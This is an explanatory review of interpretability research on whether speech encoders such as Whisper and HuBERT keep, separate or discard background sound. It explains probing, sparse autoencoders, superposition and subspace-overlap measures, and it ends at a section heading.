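# Whether speech encoders separate foreground speech from background audio internally

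## What would it mean for a speech encoder to separate speech from background sound?

A speech encoder is the part of a speech model that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short slice of time, which a later component uses to produce a transcript. Most recordings also contain background sound, such as traffic, music or a second conversation. The transcript should contain only the foreground speech, meaning the words that somebody wants written down, and modern recognisers often manage this on fairly noisy recordings. But we can't tell from a clean transcript whether the encoder removed the background sound or kept it in a form that later stages ignore, because both can lead to the same words.

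Most work on the question studies the internals of two models, Whisper and HuBERT. Both produce one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, but their training favored keeping or dropping background sound for quite different reasons.

### From sound to vectors

Whisper is a family of speech recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how it processes audio. The front end divides audio sampled 16,000 times a second into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. For each window, it computes the logarithm of the energy in 80 frequency bands on the mel scale, which packs bands densely at low frequencies, roughly as human hearing does. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a picture with 80 rows and 100 columns per second. Two convolutional layers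 (small filters that slide along the time axis) then halve the number of columns. According to *DiCoW* (2025), which adapts Whisper to pick out one speaker, these layers turn the 3,000 columns of a 30-second segment into 1,500 vectors.

Those vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer first combines information across all the frames' vectors, then transforms each vector separately, and adds the results to the existing vectors. The smallest Whisper model has 4 encoder layers and vectors of 384 numbers, Whisper small has 12 layers and vectors of 768, and the large model has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280. Because the layers combine information across frames, a vector that nominally represents one fiftieth of a second of speech can also contain information about music that played ten seconds earlier.

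A second transformer stack, the decoder, generates the transcript piece by piece from the encoder's output. Radford and colleagues trained the two stacks together on 680,000 hours of web audio paired with transcripts. In the original training run, they relied on the variety of the audio and added no artificial noise. They also kept some segments without speech and trained the model to output a special no-speech marker for them. Training therefore encourages Whisper to represent whether anyone is talking, but not obviously whether a noise comes from a dog or a drill.

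HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) learned from audio without transcripts. Seven convolutional layers turn the raw waveform into vectors without first computing a spectrogram. Training hides stretches of ten frames, and the transformer must predict a label for each hidden frame from the frames around it. The labels come from k-means clustering, which groups similar frames. The first round sorts simple spectral measurements into 100 groups, and the second sorts vectors from the sixth layer of the first-round model into 500. The base version has 12 layers and 768 dimensions and learned from 960 hours of read audiobooks. HuBERT has no decoder, so getting words from it requires training a further output layer.

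This objective rewards predicting anything that moves a frame from one cluster to another, including background sound, and makes no distinction for words. Audiobooks contain comparatively little background sound, though. Hsu and colleagues open their paper by saying that complete awareness of a situation would require modelling the engines, coughs and birdsong that overlap with a voice. Experiments are needed to show whether training on audiobooks teaches a model to do this.

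### Present, readable, used

The simplest tool for looking inside an encoder is a linear probe. A researcher freezes the encoder, collects its vectors $h$ for recordings with known labels (such as music or no music), and trains a classifier $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ to predict the labels. If the classifier predicts the labels of new recordings well, a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates is enough to recover the label.

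A linear probe can fail to detect background music even when the encoder's vectors contain that information. Suppose that music raised one coordinate of the vector during vowels and lowered it during consonants. Anyone who knew whether a frame was a vowel or a consonant could then tell from that coordinate whether music was playing, but no single linear boundary would separate the frames with music from those without it. A probe with hidden layers could find the information, which is why researchers use both kinds of probe, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains in its review of interpretability methods.

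A high probe score is also limited evidence. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), it shows that information is available, but not how much that information shapes the representation. For example, a probe might detect rain almost perfectly from a direction that accounts for a hundredth of the variation. The probe may also be detecting something else that correlates with the label. If all the music in a test set comes from studio podcasts, a "music" probe may be detecting the studio microphone instead of the music.

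A model can also carry information that none of its later stages use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that probing results do not equally support all conclusions about which features a model uses, though it reports a common view that a linear probe finds them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests use directly by deleting the information from the vector, letting the model run on, and comparing its output with the original. In a language model, high probe accuracy did not mean that the model relied on the property for its predictions. The same test on Whisper would delete the background information and check whether the transcript changes. For HuBERT, one must first choose which output to test, since the cluster predictions and a recogniser trained on top may depend on different information.

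Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used them to split a language model's vectors into a few active ingredients from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, the network computes

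$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z).$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy $\hat{h}$ of the original vector. The second penalises activity in $z$, commonly through the sum of its absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one SAE feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is how strongly that feature is active in the frame. Some versions drop the penalty and have $\sigma$ keep only the largest activations. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs of this kind for Whisper small, expanding 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active per frame. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one thing, such as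 a consonant or a siren.

### Four things the encoder could do

Let $s$ be a clip of speech, $n$ a clip of background sound, and $h(\cdot)$ the vector that a chosen layer produces at a chosen frame. Sound pressures add in air, so the mixture is $s + n$. How $h(s+n)$ relates to $h(s)$ and $h(n)$ is an open question.

The encoder could discard the background, so that by some layer $h(s+n)$ nearly equals $h(s)$ whatever $n$ is. Any such claim must specify the layer, because the first layer receives everything. Gong and colleagues found in 2023 that background noise survives into Whisper's deepest layers. Sadov notes this result in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* and also gives the natural argument for expecting a transcription model to discard noise, which is that noise never reaches the transcript and leaving it out frees room for speech.

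Or the background could have a subspace to itself, a set of directions along which speech does not vary. Removing that set would leave the speech code whole. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, make this checkable with four measurements, here applied to background sound:

- Retention is how well a probe recovers the background from inside the proposed subspace.
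- Leakage is how well a probe recovers it from everything outside.
- Purity is how badly a probe for speech does inside the subspace.
- Interference is how badly the speech probe does after the subspace has gone.

A clean result has high retention and purity with low leakage and interference. High retention alone is weak evidence of separation. In the language model BERT, Naowarat and colleagues found two different subspaces that both preserved gender information well, and removing one of them still left plenty of that information in the rest of the representation. Background speech also seems to fit this picture less well than other background sounds. A second talker produces the same vowels and consonants as the first, so the encoder cannot keep the two apart merely by reserving some directions for speech sounds and others for noises. It would also need some way to mark which talker produced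 each sound.

Third, speech and background could have distinct features that together outnumber the dimensions of the space, so that their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows when it arises in small networks. The vector $h$ is still a sum of feature directions $W_i$, each multiplied by its feature's strength, but the overlap makes those strengths harder to recover from $h$.

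Finally, the code could be non-additive, so that the vector for a vowel over music is not the vowel's vector plus a contribution from the music. Such a code would not be decomposable as Elhage and colleagues define it, because the meaning of each feature would depend on the values of the others. Whisper's input is already partly non-additive because it uses the logarithm of power. If speech has power 100 and noise has power 1 in one cell of the spectrogram, the base-10 logarithm is 2 for the speech alone and 2.004 for the mixture (ignoring phase), so the noise barely changes the value. If the powers are swapped, the speech barely changes it. HuBERT's waveform input is exactly additive, but its later layers need not preserve the sum.

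Whether a code is non-additive depends on which features are listed, as Elhage and colleagues remark of linearity in general. If "the sound *s* over music" counts as a single feature, such a code can be described as a sum again, but the dictionary then grows with every combination of speech sound and background. An encoder can also mix the options. For example, it can give music in general its own direction, discard which instrument is playing, and blur consonants whenever the music gets loud.

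### Overlap and interference

People often take overlapping directions as proof that background contaminates speech. The geometry does not support that without further conditions.

Let $u$ be a unit vector for some speech feature and $v$ a unit vector for a background feature, with a cosine of 0.2 between them. A frame contains one unit of the speech feature and three of the background: $h = 1u + 3v$. Reading along $u$ gives

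$$u \cdot h = 1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6,$$

which is 60% too high. But nothing obliges a later layer to read along $u$. Take instead

$$r = \frac{u - 0.2\,v}{0.96}.$$

This direction has a dot product of exactly 1 with $u$ and exactly 0 with $v$, so $r \cdot h = 1$ however loud the background becomes. Because $r$ has length 1.02, it magnifies unrelated noise in the vector by only 2%. With a cosine of 0.9, the length would be 2.29, and the magnified noise would start to matter. So a measured cosine of 0.2 between "the speech direction" and "the noise direction" shows that a naive reading goes wrong, but it is little evidence about whether the model's own reading goes wrong.

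Elhage and colleagues define superposition using a matrix $W$ whose columns are the feature directions. The features are in superposition if $W^{\top}W$, the table of all inner products between directions, has no inverse. For $u$ and $v$, the determinant of $W^{\top}W$ is 0.96, so an inverse exists and the two directions are not in superposition, even though they overlap.

Three unit directions $w_1, w_2, w_3$ spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so any linear reader that returns 1 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$ must return −1 for $w_3$. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ represent two consonants and $w_3$ represents the hum of a fan, the reader returns 1 − 1 = 0 for a frame that contains the first consonant and an equally strong hum, because the hum cancels the consonant.

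Training can still favor this arrangement if the features seldom occur together. When only the hum is active, the reader gives −1, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the error. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. With an opposite pair, the network can represent either feature alone but not both at once.

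Features can interfere less in large vectors than in a plane. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, so a background feature at strength 3 shifts a naive reading of a speech feature by only about 0.1. The error grows as more features become active: 49 others at strength 1, with random signs, give a typical error of 0.25. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity and on tolerance for small errors, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning, and frequent features may need directions that overlap less with others. Speech sounds are frequent, since nearly every speech frame has one. A fan that hums through a whole recording is not sparse within that recording either.

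Elhage and colleagues also found that features which regularly occur together tend to take orthogonal directions, while features that exclude each other tend to take opposite ones. If the same holds for speech encoders, one trained on plenty of talk over music would tend to represent the two in orthogonal directions, and sounds that mostly occurred without speech would probably be harder to separate from it. This is a guess based on toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real ones.

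The toy model shows that testing an encoder only on isolated sounds can miss interference between features. A sound played alone is close to the case in which superposition does no harm. An experiment on isolated recordings can therefore find clear features for dogs and for vowels, even if the two interfere badly with each other whenever a dog barks during a vowel.

### The same speech, with and without the sound

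To tell the four possibilities apart, an experiment needs the same speech alone, the same sound alone, and the two together. The experimenter fixes the loudness through the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the background in decibels. *Soft Clustering Anchors for Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2026), which trains an encoder on such mixtures, gives the standard recipe. With $E$ for the average power of a clip, the mixture is

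$$s + \alpha n, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{E_s}{10^{\text{SNR}/10}\,E_n}}.$$

For two clips of equal power, $\alpha$ is 0.1 at 20 dB, 1 at 0 dB and about 3.2 at −10 dB. Testing at several levels matters because a code can look additive when the background is faint but stop being additive when it is loud.

The speech is identical in both conditions, so each frame of the mixture has an exact partner in the clean recording, with the same vowel from the same speaker at the same instant. Crossing every speech clip with every sound also breaks accidental links of the podcast-and-microphone kind. With a stretch of silence as a fourth recording to fix the zero point, one can compute what the mixture contains beyond the sum of its parts:

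$$h(s+\alpha n) - h(s) - h(\alpha n) + h(0).$$

In the earlier example, the reading along $u$ is 1 for the speech alone, 0 for silence and 1.6 for the mixture. From mixtures alone, the speech feature would look damaged. If the sound alone gives 0.6, the remainder is zero, so the speech and the sound only overlap along $u$, and a better readout can cancel the overlap. If the mixture had given 0.9 and the sound alone still gave 0.6, the remainder would be −0.7, and the background would have changed how the encoder represents the speech.

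Some departures from additivity are harmless. Whisper ends its encoder with a normalisation that rescales every vector to a standard size. The vector $1u + 3v$ has length 3.35, so after rescaling, the speech part shrinks from 1 to 0.30. All the speech features in that frame shrink by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. A test of additivity should also include the vectors from before this step, or it will count the rescaling as a change in how the encoder represents speech.

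| If the background is… | Probes | Projecting out the background | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| discarded | Background label at chance in mixtures. A speech probe trained on clean recordings still works. | Nothing to remove, so the effect equals that of removing random directions. | The mixture activates the same features as the speech alone. |
| in its own subspace | Both speech and background readable. The clean-trained speech probe still works. | The background label drops to chance and speech stays intact. The vector moves back towards its clean partner. | The mixture activates the speech's features plus the sound's features, at the same strengths. |
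| in superposition with speech | Both largely readable, with errors that grow as more features become active. | Some speech features lose strength along with the background. | Roughly the two sets combined, with some features missing, weakened or falsely active. |
| coded non-additively with speech | The clean-trained speech probe fails on mixtures. A probe trained on mixtures does better. | Directions found from isolated sounds remove little in mixtures, or damage speech. | Features appear that neither recording activates alone, and some speech features disappear. |

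Projecting out means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along the background directions, and the result depends on the kind of projection. In the example with cosine 0.2, an orthogonal projection turns $u$ into $u - 0.2v$, which alters the speech vector slightly. An oblique projection, which moves along $v$ until it reaches the speech direction, leaves $u$ unchanged. LEACE, the removal method that did best overall in the comparison by Naowarat and colleagues, is generally oblique. Damage to speech after a crude removal, such as an orthogonal projection, is therefore weak evidence for the third row of the table.

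Any removal also needs a control in which random directions are deleted instead. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that an older method failed this check in two of three cases, because deleting random directions from a language model hurt its main task more than deleting the supposedly relevant ones did.

Falling accuracy in noise fits every row of the table, because loud noise destroys evidence about the speech. *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) mixed audiobook speech with environmental sounds at seven levels from −10 to 20 dB and found that HuBERT and two similar encoders retained less phonetic information in every layer as the noise rose. The probe was trained on noisy speech, so the drop can't come only from a mismatch between clean training data and noisy test data. It could still come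 from masking in the audio, from the encoder, or from both. The gap between a speech probe trained on clean recordings and one trained on mixtures, both tested on the same mixtures, helps separate these causes. Masking lowers the accuracy of both probes, while a change in how the encoder represents speech mainly affects the one trained on clean recordings.

Distances between vectors also need a reference for scale. *Quieter Than the Room* (2026) uses the natural one, how far a representation moves when a person says the same thing again. On five self-supervised encoders (trained, like HuBERT, without transcripts), white noise, pink noise or a chord added only in the pauses moved the representation as far as a repeat take did, at levels still 24 to 34 dB below the recordings' estimated background noise. Whisper needed louder additions, 4 to 18 dB below that background. These shifts rule out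 the strictest form of discarding, in which the vectors would not move at all. They are compatible with everything else in the table, since a vector can move far along directions that no speech feature uses.

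## Does background sound survive inside the encoder?

Adding noise to a recording can shift an encoder's vectors even if they retain nothing recognisable about the noise. Part of the shift may come from the noise masking speech, and the rest may be too garbled to tell rain from a vacuum cleaner. Showing that the encoder keeps useful information about the background therefore requires a classifier that can recover something about it, such as its type or level, from a deep layer. Researchers once expected this to fail for a good speech recogniser, because they thought recognisers became robust by removing noise layer by layer.

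### The case for layer-by-layer denoising

Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) offered audible evidence for that expectation in *What Does a Network Layer Hear?*. They trained small recognisers of two designs on 100 hours of audiobooks. One design had five recurrent layers, which pass information along the recording in both directions, and the other added four convolutional layers before the recurrent ones. They trained one copy of each design on clean speech and another on speech with added noise. For every layer, they then trained a separate four-layer network to rebuild the spectrogram from that layer's vectors, and they turned the result back into audio. This network worked on one frame at a time, so it couldn't fill gaps from neighbouring frames.

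In an example from Li and colleagues, piano music plays behind the speech. The spectrogram rebuilt from the first recurrent layer still showed the piano when the recogniser was trained on clean speech, but most of the piano was gone by that layer when it was trained on noisy speech. A standard intelligibility score fell with depth in both recognisers, and the gap between them widened from the first recurrent layer to the last. Li and colleagues suspected that the first few recurrent layers remove background noise. The speaker's identity also faded with depth. A speaker-verification system had an error rate of about 4% on clean speech rebuilt from the first convolutional layer. On speech rebuilt from the last recurrent layer, the error rate was 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

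Rebuilding a spectrogram is a demanding test of whether background sound survives, though. The network minimises its average error over 80 frequency bands, so a layer could encode that a piano is playing without holding enough detail to reconstruct the notes. The recognisers were also weak, and even the best got 22.5% of the words wrong on clean audiobooks.

### Sound classes in Whisper's last layer

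In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) tried only to identify the type of sound, and they used a far more robust speech recogniser. They froze the encoder of Whisper-Large and fed it ESC-50, a set of 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes, such as sheep, church bells and breaking glass. They then trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each of the encoder's 32 layers to predict the class. Using the last layer's output, averaged over time, the classifier got 87.0% right. If Whisper discarded everything but speech, accuracy in the deep layers should have fallen towards 2%, the rate for guessing.

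They ran similar readouts on HuBERT X-Large and on wav2vec 2.0 Large Robust, another encoder whose pretraining used no transcripts. They also tested on AudioSet, a collection of over two million ten-second YouTube clips with 527 possible labels. The AudioSet scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right labels rank above the wrong ones.

| Frozen encoder | Layers read | ESC-50 accuracy | AudioSet, 20,000 training clips | AudioSet, 2 million training clips |
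|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large | last only | 87.0% | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| Whisper-Large | weighted average of all | 90.2% | 25.7 | 32.4 |
| HuBERT X-Large | weighted average of all | 82.2% | 18.5 | not run |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large Robust | weighted average of all | 78.5% | 18.1 | not run |

AST, a network designed for sound classification and trained end to end on the task, reached 88.8% on ESC-50. A speech recogniser trained without sound labels did about as well with a linear layer on top.

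The other recognisers matched the older work's predictions more closely than Whisper did, since their accuracy fell in the deeper layers and Whisper's did not. HuBERT therefore seems to lose some background information in its deeper layers, although a readout from all its layers together still identifies four sounds in five. *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?* (2024) reports scores of roughly 96 to 98% for several HuBERT layers on an environmental-sound task, so training on audiobooks doesn't prevent HuBERT from encoding other sounds.

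Whisper's last layer doesn't retain everything either. With a hundred times more AudioSet training data, the all-layer readout rose from 25.7 to 32.4, but the last-layer readout did not improve. This suggests that some distinctions available in earlier layers are no longer linearly readable in the last one. Different ESC-50 classes were also easiest to read at different layers.

The 87.0% figure needs some caution. *Whisper-AuT* (2026), which retrains Whisper's encoder on a mix of speech and other audio, ran what looks like the same test on the original Whisper-large-v3 and got 54.5%. The model versions and training settings may differ, and padding might also matter. Whisper normally pads every input to 30 seconds, so five-sixths of an average over the full length would be padding for a five-second clip. It is unclear whether either explanation accounts for the 33-point gap. Retraining raised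 the ESC-50 score to 77.5% while keyword spotting stayed at about 88%, so better access to background sound did not reduce performance on that speech task. Even 54.5% is 27 times the rate for guessing, so the original encoder does not completely discard isolated sounds.

Noise can also remain readable while taking up little of the representation. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) measured how far the overall distribution of each encoder's vectors moves when audio degrades. On a normalised scale, Whisper's sensitivity was 0.23 to added noise and 0.14 to reverberation, compared with 0.46 and 0.44 for VGGish, a general audio network. The paper attributes Whisper's lower sensitivity to training for transcription, which rewards representations that noise doesn't disturb much. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' result, and Whisper may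 well suppress background sound without eliminating it.

### When somebody is speaking

ESC-50 clips are mostly sounds on their own, and an encoder might represent rain differently when speech is also present. AudioSet is a partial exception, since *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that about a million of its clips contain speech. A small transformer using all of Whisper's frozen layers scored 42.1 on AudioSet, not far below AST's 45.9. It would be hard to get that close while failing on every clip with speech. But the score pools clips with and without speech, so it doesn't measure how much speech lowers performance.

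In *Whilter*, Ravenscroft, Close and colleagues (2025) worked with speech from the web, where music and noise occur naturally. They fed a weighted sum of the 12 layers of a frozen Whisper small encoder into a four-layer transformer classifier. They trained the classifier first on artificial mixtures and then on 18,346 recordings labelled by people, and tested it on another 1,716. It missed 9.2% of the recordings with background music and falsely detected music in 6.5% of those without. It did much worse on noise, missing 45.7% of the noisy recordings.

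The labels may explain much of the trouble with noise. With the same classifier on top, BEATs, a general audio model, also missed 9.2% of the music and still missed 36.4% of the noise. Ravenscroft and colleagues concede that annotators may have disagreed about how noisy a recording must be to count as noisy. The music result is more convincing, although the classifier, a four-layer transformer, can piece together information that no linear probe would find. Music on the web also tends to accompany particular kinds of programme, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those.

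Artificial mixing avoids that last problem. In *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR*, Gopal, Anshul and colleagues (2025) passed noisy speech through a frozen Whisper medium encoder and trained extra modules on its output, including a classifier for the type of noise. On new speakers, the classifier correctly identified which of ten noise types was present in 98.23% of recordings. Those ten types also appeared in training, so it may have learned to recognise particular noise recordings. However, in a plot of its internal features for a second dataset, recordings from cafés, buses and streets formed separate clusters, even though the model had not trained on those types. Because the added modules learned from noise labels, the 98% measures what training can extract from Whisper's output, and a plain linear probe might find less.

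Background sound can change the encoder's vectors for speech even when it masks none of that speech. *Quieter Than the Room* added sounds only in the pauses between stretches of speech, then looked only at speech frames whose local stretch of audio contained none of the added sound. The average vector of these frames still shifted about 0.28 times as far as the average over all frames. The effect on a frame shrank with distance from the sound and levelled off after about 200 milliseconds without disappearing. Since the audio behind these frames was unchanged, the added sound must have affected their vectors through the layers that combine information across time.

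Such traces do not necessarily do much harm. At 20 dB, sounds that overlapped most of the speech raised the word error rate by 5.6 percentage points, while sounds that filled most of the pauses raised it by 0.5 points. Yet at quiet to moderate levels, the sounds in pauses usually moved the averaged representation further than the overlapping sounds did, presumably along directions that matter little for recognizing words.

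In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the result closest to the old picture in recent recognisers. They trained linear probes on each layer of two English NVIDIA recognisers, both built on the Conformer, a transformer with added convolutions. One labels frames independently (CTC), and the other (RNN-T) also uses its previous output. The probes were trained to identify which of six conditions a recording came from, including clipping, telephone coding and reverberation, and to estimate its SNR.

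| Readable from | CTC, early layers | CTC, last layer | RNN-T, early layers | RNN-T, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording condition (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| SNR (share of variance explained) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

As these properties faded, the letters became easier to read. In the CTC model, accuracy for the letter in each frame rose from 0.81 to 0.99 over the last three layers. The final figure is partly circular, because Sayed and colleagues took the letter labels from the model's own last layer, but the upward trend is clear. Both encoders mostly replace information about the recording with information about the text, and much of this happens in the late layers. Even so, the condition can still be identified from the last layer about 40% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing.

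The Whisper and Conformer experiments measured different things, so they don't establish that Whisper retains noise and Conformers remove it. Clipping and telephone coding distort the speech itself, and a recogniser has to undo that distortion to find the words, whereas a barking dog is a separate source. An encoder could also lose the exact SNR but keep the kind of background sound. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025) reports that a "noisy" label could be read with 90.0% accuracy at layer 27 of Whisper-large-v3, but that label only separates the easier recordings in an audiobook collection from the harder ones.

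Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would train a linear probe for many sound classes on each Whisper layer, using controlled mixtures at several SNRs. Without it, we don't know how quickly the 87% falls once somebody starts talking, or whether it falls faster in late layers than in early ones. But it is no longer plausible that Whisper discards background sound completely, because music and noise types remain recoverable from its vectors while people speak, and information about sounds in pauses leaks into the vectors for the surrounding speech. The evidence so far suggests that HuBERT and the Conformers lose some, but not all, background information in their deeper layers.

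### Does Whisper use what it retains?

Gong and colleagues concluded that Whisper also uses the background sound that survives, first encoding the type of noise and then transcribing the speech conditioned on it. If so, the encoder would process the same unclear consonant differently over engine noise than over crowd noise. Engineers had built this conditioning into earlier recognisers by supplying the noise type as an extra input, whereas Whisper would have learned it from varied training data.

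To support this, Gong and colleagues compared two measurements for each of the 50 ESC-50 sound classes. One was how well the linear probe on the last layer recognised the class. The other was how much Whisper's word error rate on audiobook speech rose when the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 20 dB to −10 dB, where the background sound has ten times the power of the speech. Sounds that the probe recognised well tended to raise the error rate less. Some easily recognised sounds still raised it a lot, which Gong and colleagues attributed to heavy overlap with speech. Few sounds were hard to recognise but had little effect on the error rate. They therefore concluded that the potential to recognise a sound is necessary but not sufficient for robustness to it.

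Other factors could produce this correlation. A ticking clock, for example, is distinctive, so a probe should detect it easily, and it is silent most of the time, so it leaves most of the speech untouched. Neither effect requires the encoder to use the clock's identity. *Quieter Than the Room* found that, across seven sounds, the fraction of time a sound was active had an average rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.70 with the damage it did to four speech tasks. Training data could create the same pattern, since Whisper would have more chances to learn both to represent sounds that are common in web audio and to transcribe speech through them.

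The probe's scores also come from sounds without speech, with only 40 clips per class, while the error rates come from speech mixed with sounds that were sometimes far louder than the voice. A class could be easy to identify alone and unidentifiable under speech, or the reverse. A sparsely filled corner in a plot of 50 classes is also weak support for the word "necessary".

Gong and colleagues found a similar correlation across model sizes: smaller Whisper models were both worse at recognising sounds and less robust. But Whisper small, medium and large differ little in how well they recognise sounds, while the larger models cope better with noise, so at least some of the added robustness seems to come from something other than better sound recognition. Comparisons with HuBERT are even harder to interpret, because Whisper's training data were more varied and came with transcripts. Gong and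 colleagues warn against concluding from their result that robust recognisers should retain noise, and they still recommend training for noise-invariance when data are scarce.

Deleting the background information from the encoder's representations of mixtures, without damaging the speech directions, would test the claim more directly. Whisper's transcripts should get worse if it relies on the noise type to interpret the speech, and stay the same if the decoder ignores that information. They might even improve if the information interferes with the speech code.

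Another test doesn't require access to the vectors. If the model conditions on the noise, a sample of it before the speech should help. Engine noise that also runs through the pause before a sentence should then cause fewer transcription errors than the same noise starting with the first word. The audio during the speech would be identical in both cases, so any difference in the transcript would have to come from what the model carried over from the pause.

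## Do speech and background sound lie in different subspaces?

Removing background sound from an encoder's vectors without harming the speech requires directions that carry the sound but little of the speech. Researchers have looked closely for this kind of separation, but mostly between two properties of speech, the phone (a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "cat") and the speaker's identity. In many encoders, the directions for phones and speakers are nearly perpendicular. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. The result also may not extend to background sound, since a passing car differs from a speaker's voice in relevant ways.

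### From averages to directions

Most of this work uses a method that Liu, Tang and Goldwater introduced in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023). They ran audiobook recordings of 40 speakers through an encoder and used alignment software to label each frame with one of 39 phones. For each phone, they averaged the encoder's vectors for all its frames. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the 39 averages differ most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. These directions span the phone subspace. Averaging by speaker instead gives the speaker subspace.

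Liu and colleagues measured overlap as the absolute cosine between each speaker direction and each phone direction, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. However, many small cosines can add up to a large overlap. If a speaker direction had a cosine of 0.13 with each of 39 mutually perpendicular phone directions, 39 × 0.13² = 66% of its squared length would lie in the phone subspace. Cosines also don't account for how much the averages vary along each direction, so an overlap between two minor directions counts as much as one between two major ones.

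Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, deal with both problems through a single score, cumulative residual variance (CRV). Let the rows of $Y$ be the phone averages, with their overall mean subtracted, and let the columns of $V_k$ be the $k$ speaker directions with the most variance. Projecting those directions out of $Y$ leaves this share of the phone variance:

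$$r_k = \frac{\lVert Y - YV_kV_k^{\top}\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

The score is the area under the curve of remaining phone variance against removed speaker variance. If the $k$-th speaker direction accounts for a share $p_k$ of the variance between speakers, this area is

$$\text{CRV} = \sum_k p_k\, r_k.$$

A score of 1 means the subspaces are perpendicular. Suppose that phones vary along only one direction, while speakers have 80% of their variance along one direction and 20% along another. If the phone direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the main speaker direction and 0 with the minor one, removing the main direction leaves 64% of the phone variance, and the score is 0.64. If the cosines are swapped, the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.93. Removing the phone directions from the speaker averages instead can give a different score.

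### Phones and speakers

Liu and colleagues studied encoders that learn by predicting upcoming audio. In CPC-big, whose vectors have 512 dimensions, the top 20 speaker directions had an average cosine of 0.13 with their closest phone directions, and the highest was 0.26. They also averaged the frames for every combination of speaker and phone and ran PCA on the result. Of the top 13 directions, ten lined up only with phone directions and one only with a speaker direction. The other two separated male from female voices but also varied with the phone, so speaker and phone information are not completely separated.

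They then deleted all 40 speaker directions. The error rate of a linear speaker probe rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while that of a phone probe barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.4%. Errors fell from 4.1% to 3.8% on a test that uses distances between vectors, rather than a trained probe, to measure whether phones stay distinguishable across speakers. When Liu and colleagues instead deleted 57 speaker directions learned from 251 other people, the speaker probe's error rate rose only to 65.5%. It still identified the right speaker about a third of the time, compared with one time in 40 by guessing.

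Mohamed and colleagues also found high CRV scores in five transformer encoders: HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and two versions of WavLM. Within each encoder, phone probes tended to be more accurate in layers with less overlap, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78. Phone accuracy correlated more strongly with how evenly the phone averages were spread across their own subspace, at 0.69 to 0.90 within each trained model. Low overlap with speakers may therefore help a linear probe identify phones, but the arrangement of the phones themselves seems to matter more.

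Liu and colleagues had suggested that speech encoders represent independently varying properties in orthogonal directions. Any speaker can say any phone, so knowing one reveals little about the other. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, using wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. The phone and speaker subspaces were largely orthogonal in every model, even for languages the model had not been trained on.

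The more informative test involved lexical tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes words in languages such as Mandarin. Tones depend partly on phones, because some kinds of syllable allow only certain tones. The dependence between tones and the final phones of syllables, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai. Tone and phone subspaces overlapped least on Mandarin speech and most on Thai, as the hypothesis predicts. However, three languages would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and Gubian and colleagues call the result far from conclusive.

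The method does find overlap when properties depend on each other. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) compares speaker identity with traits such as gender and whether the person is a native speaker. At one layer, the main directions for identity and for these traits were strongly correlated. This is expected, because a speaker's identity determines these traits.

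### How much orthogonality comes by chance?
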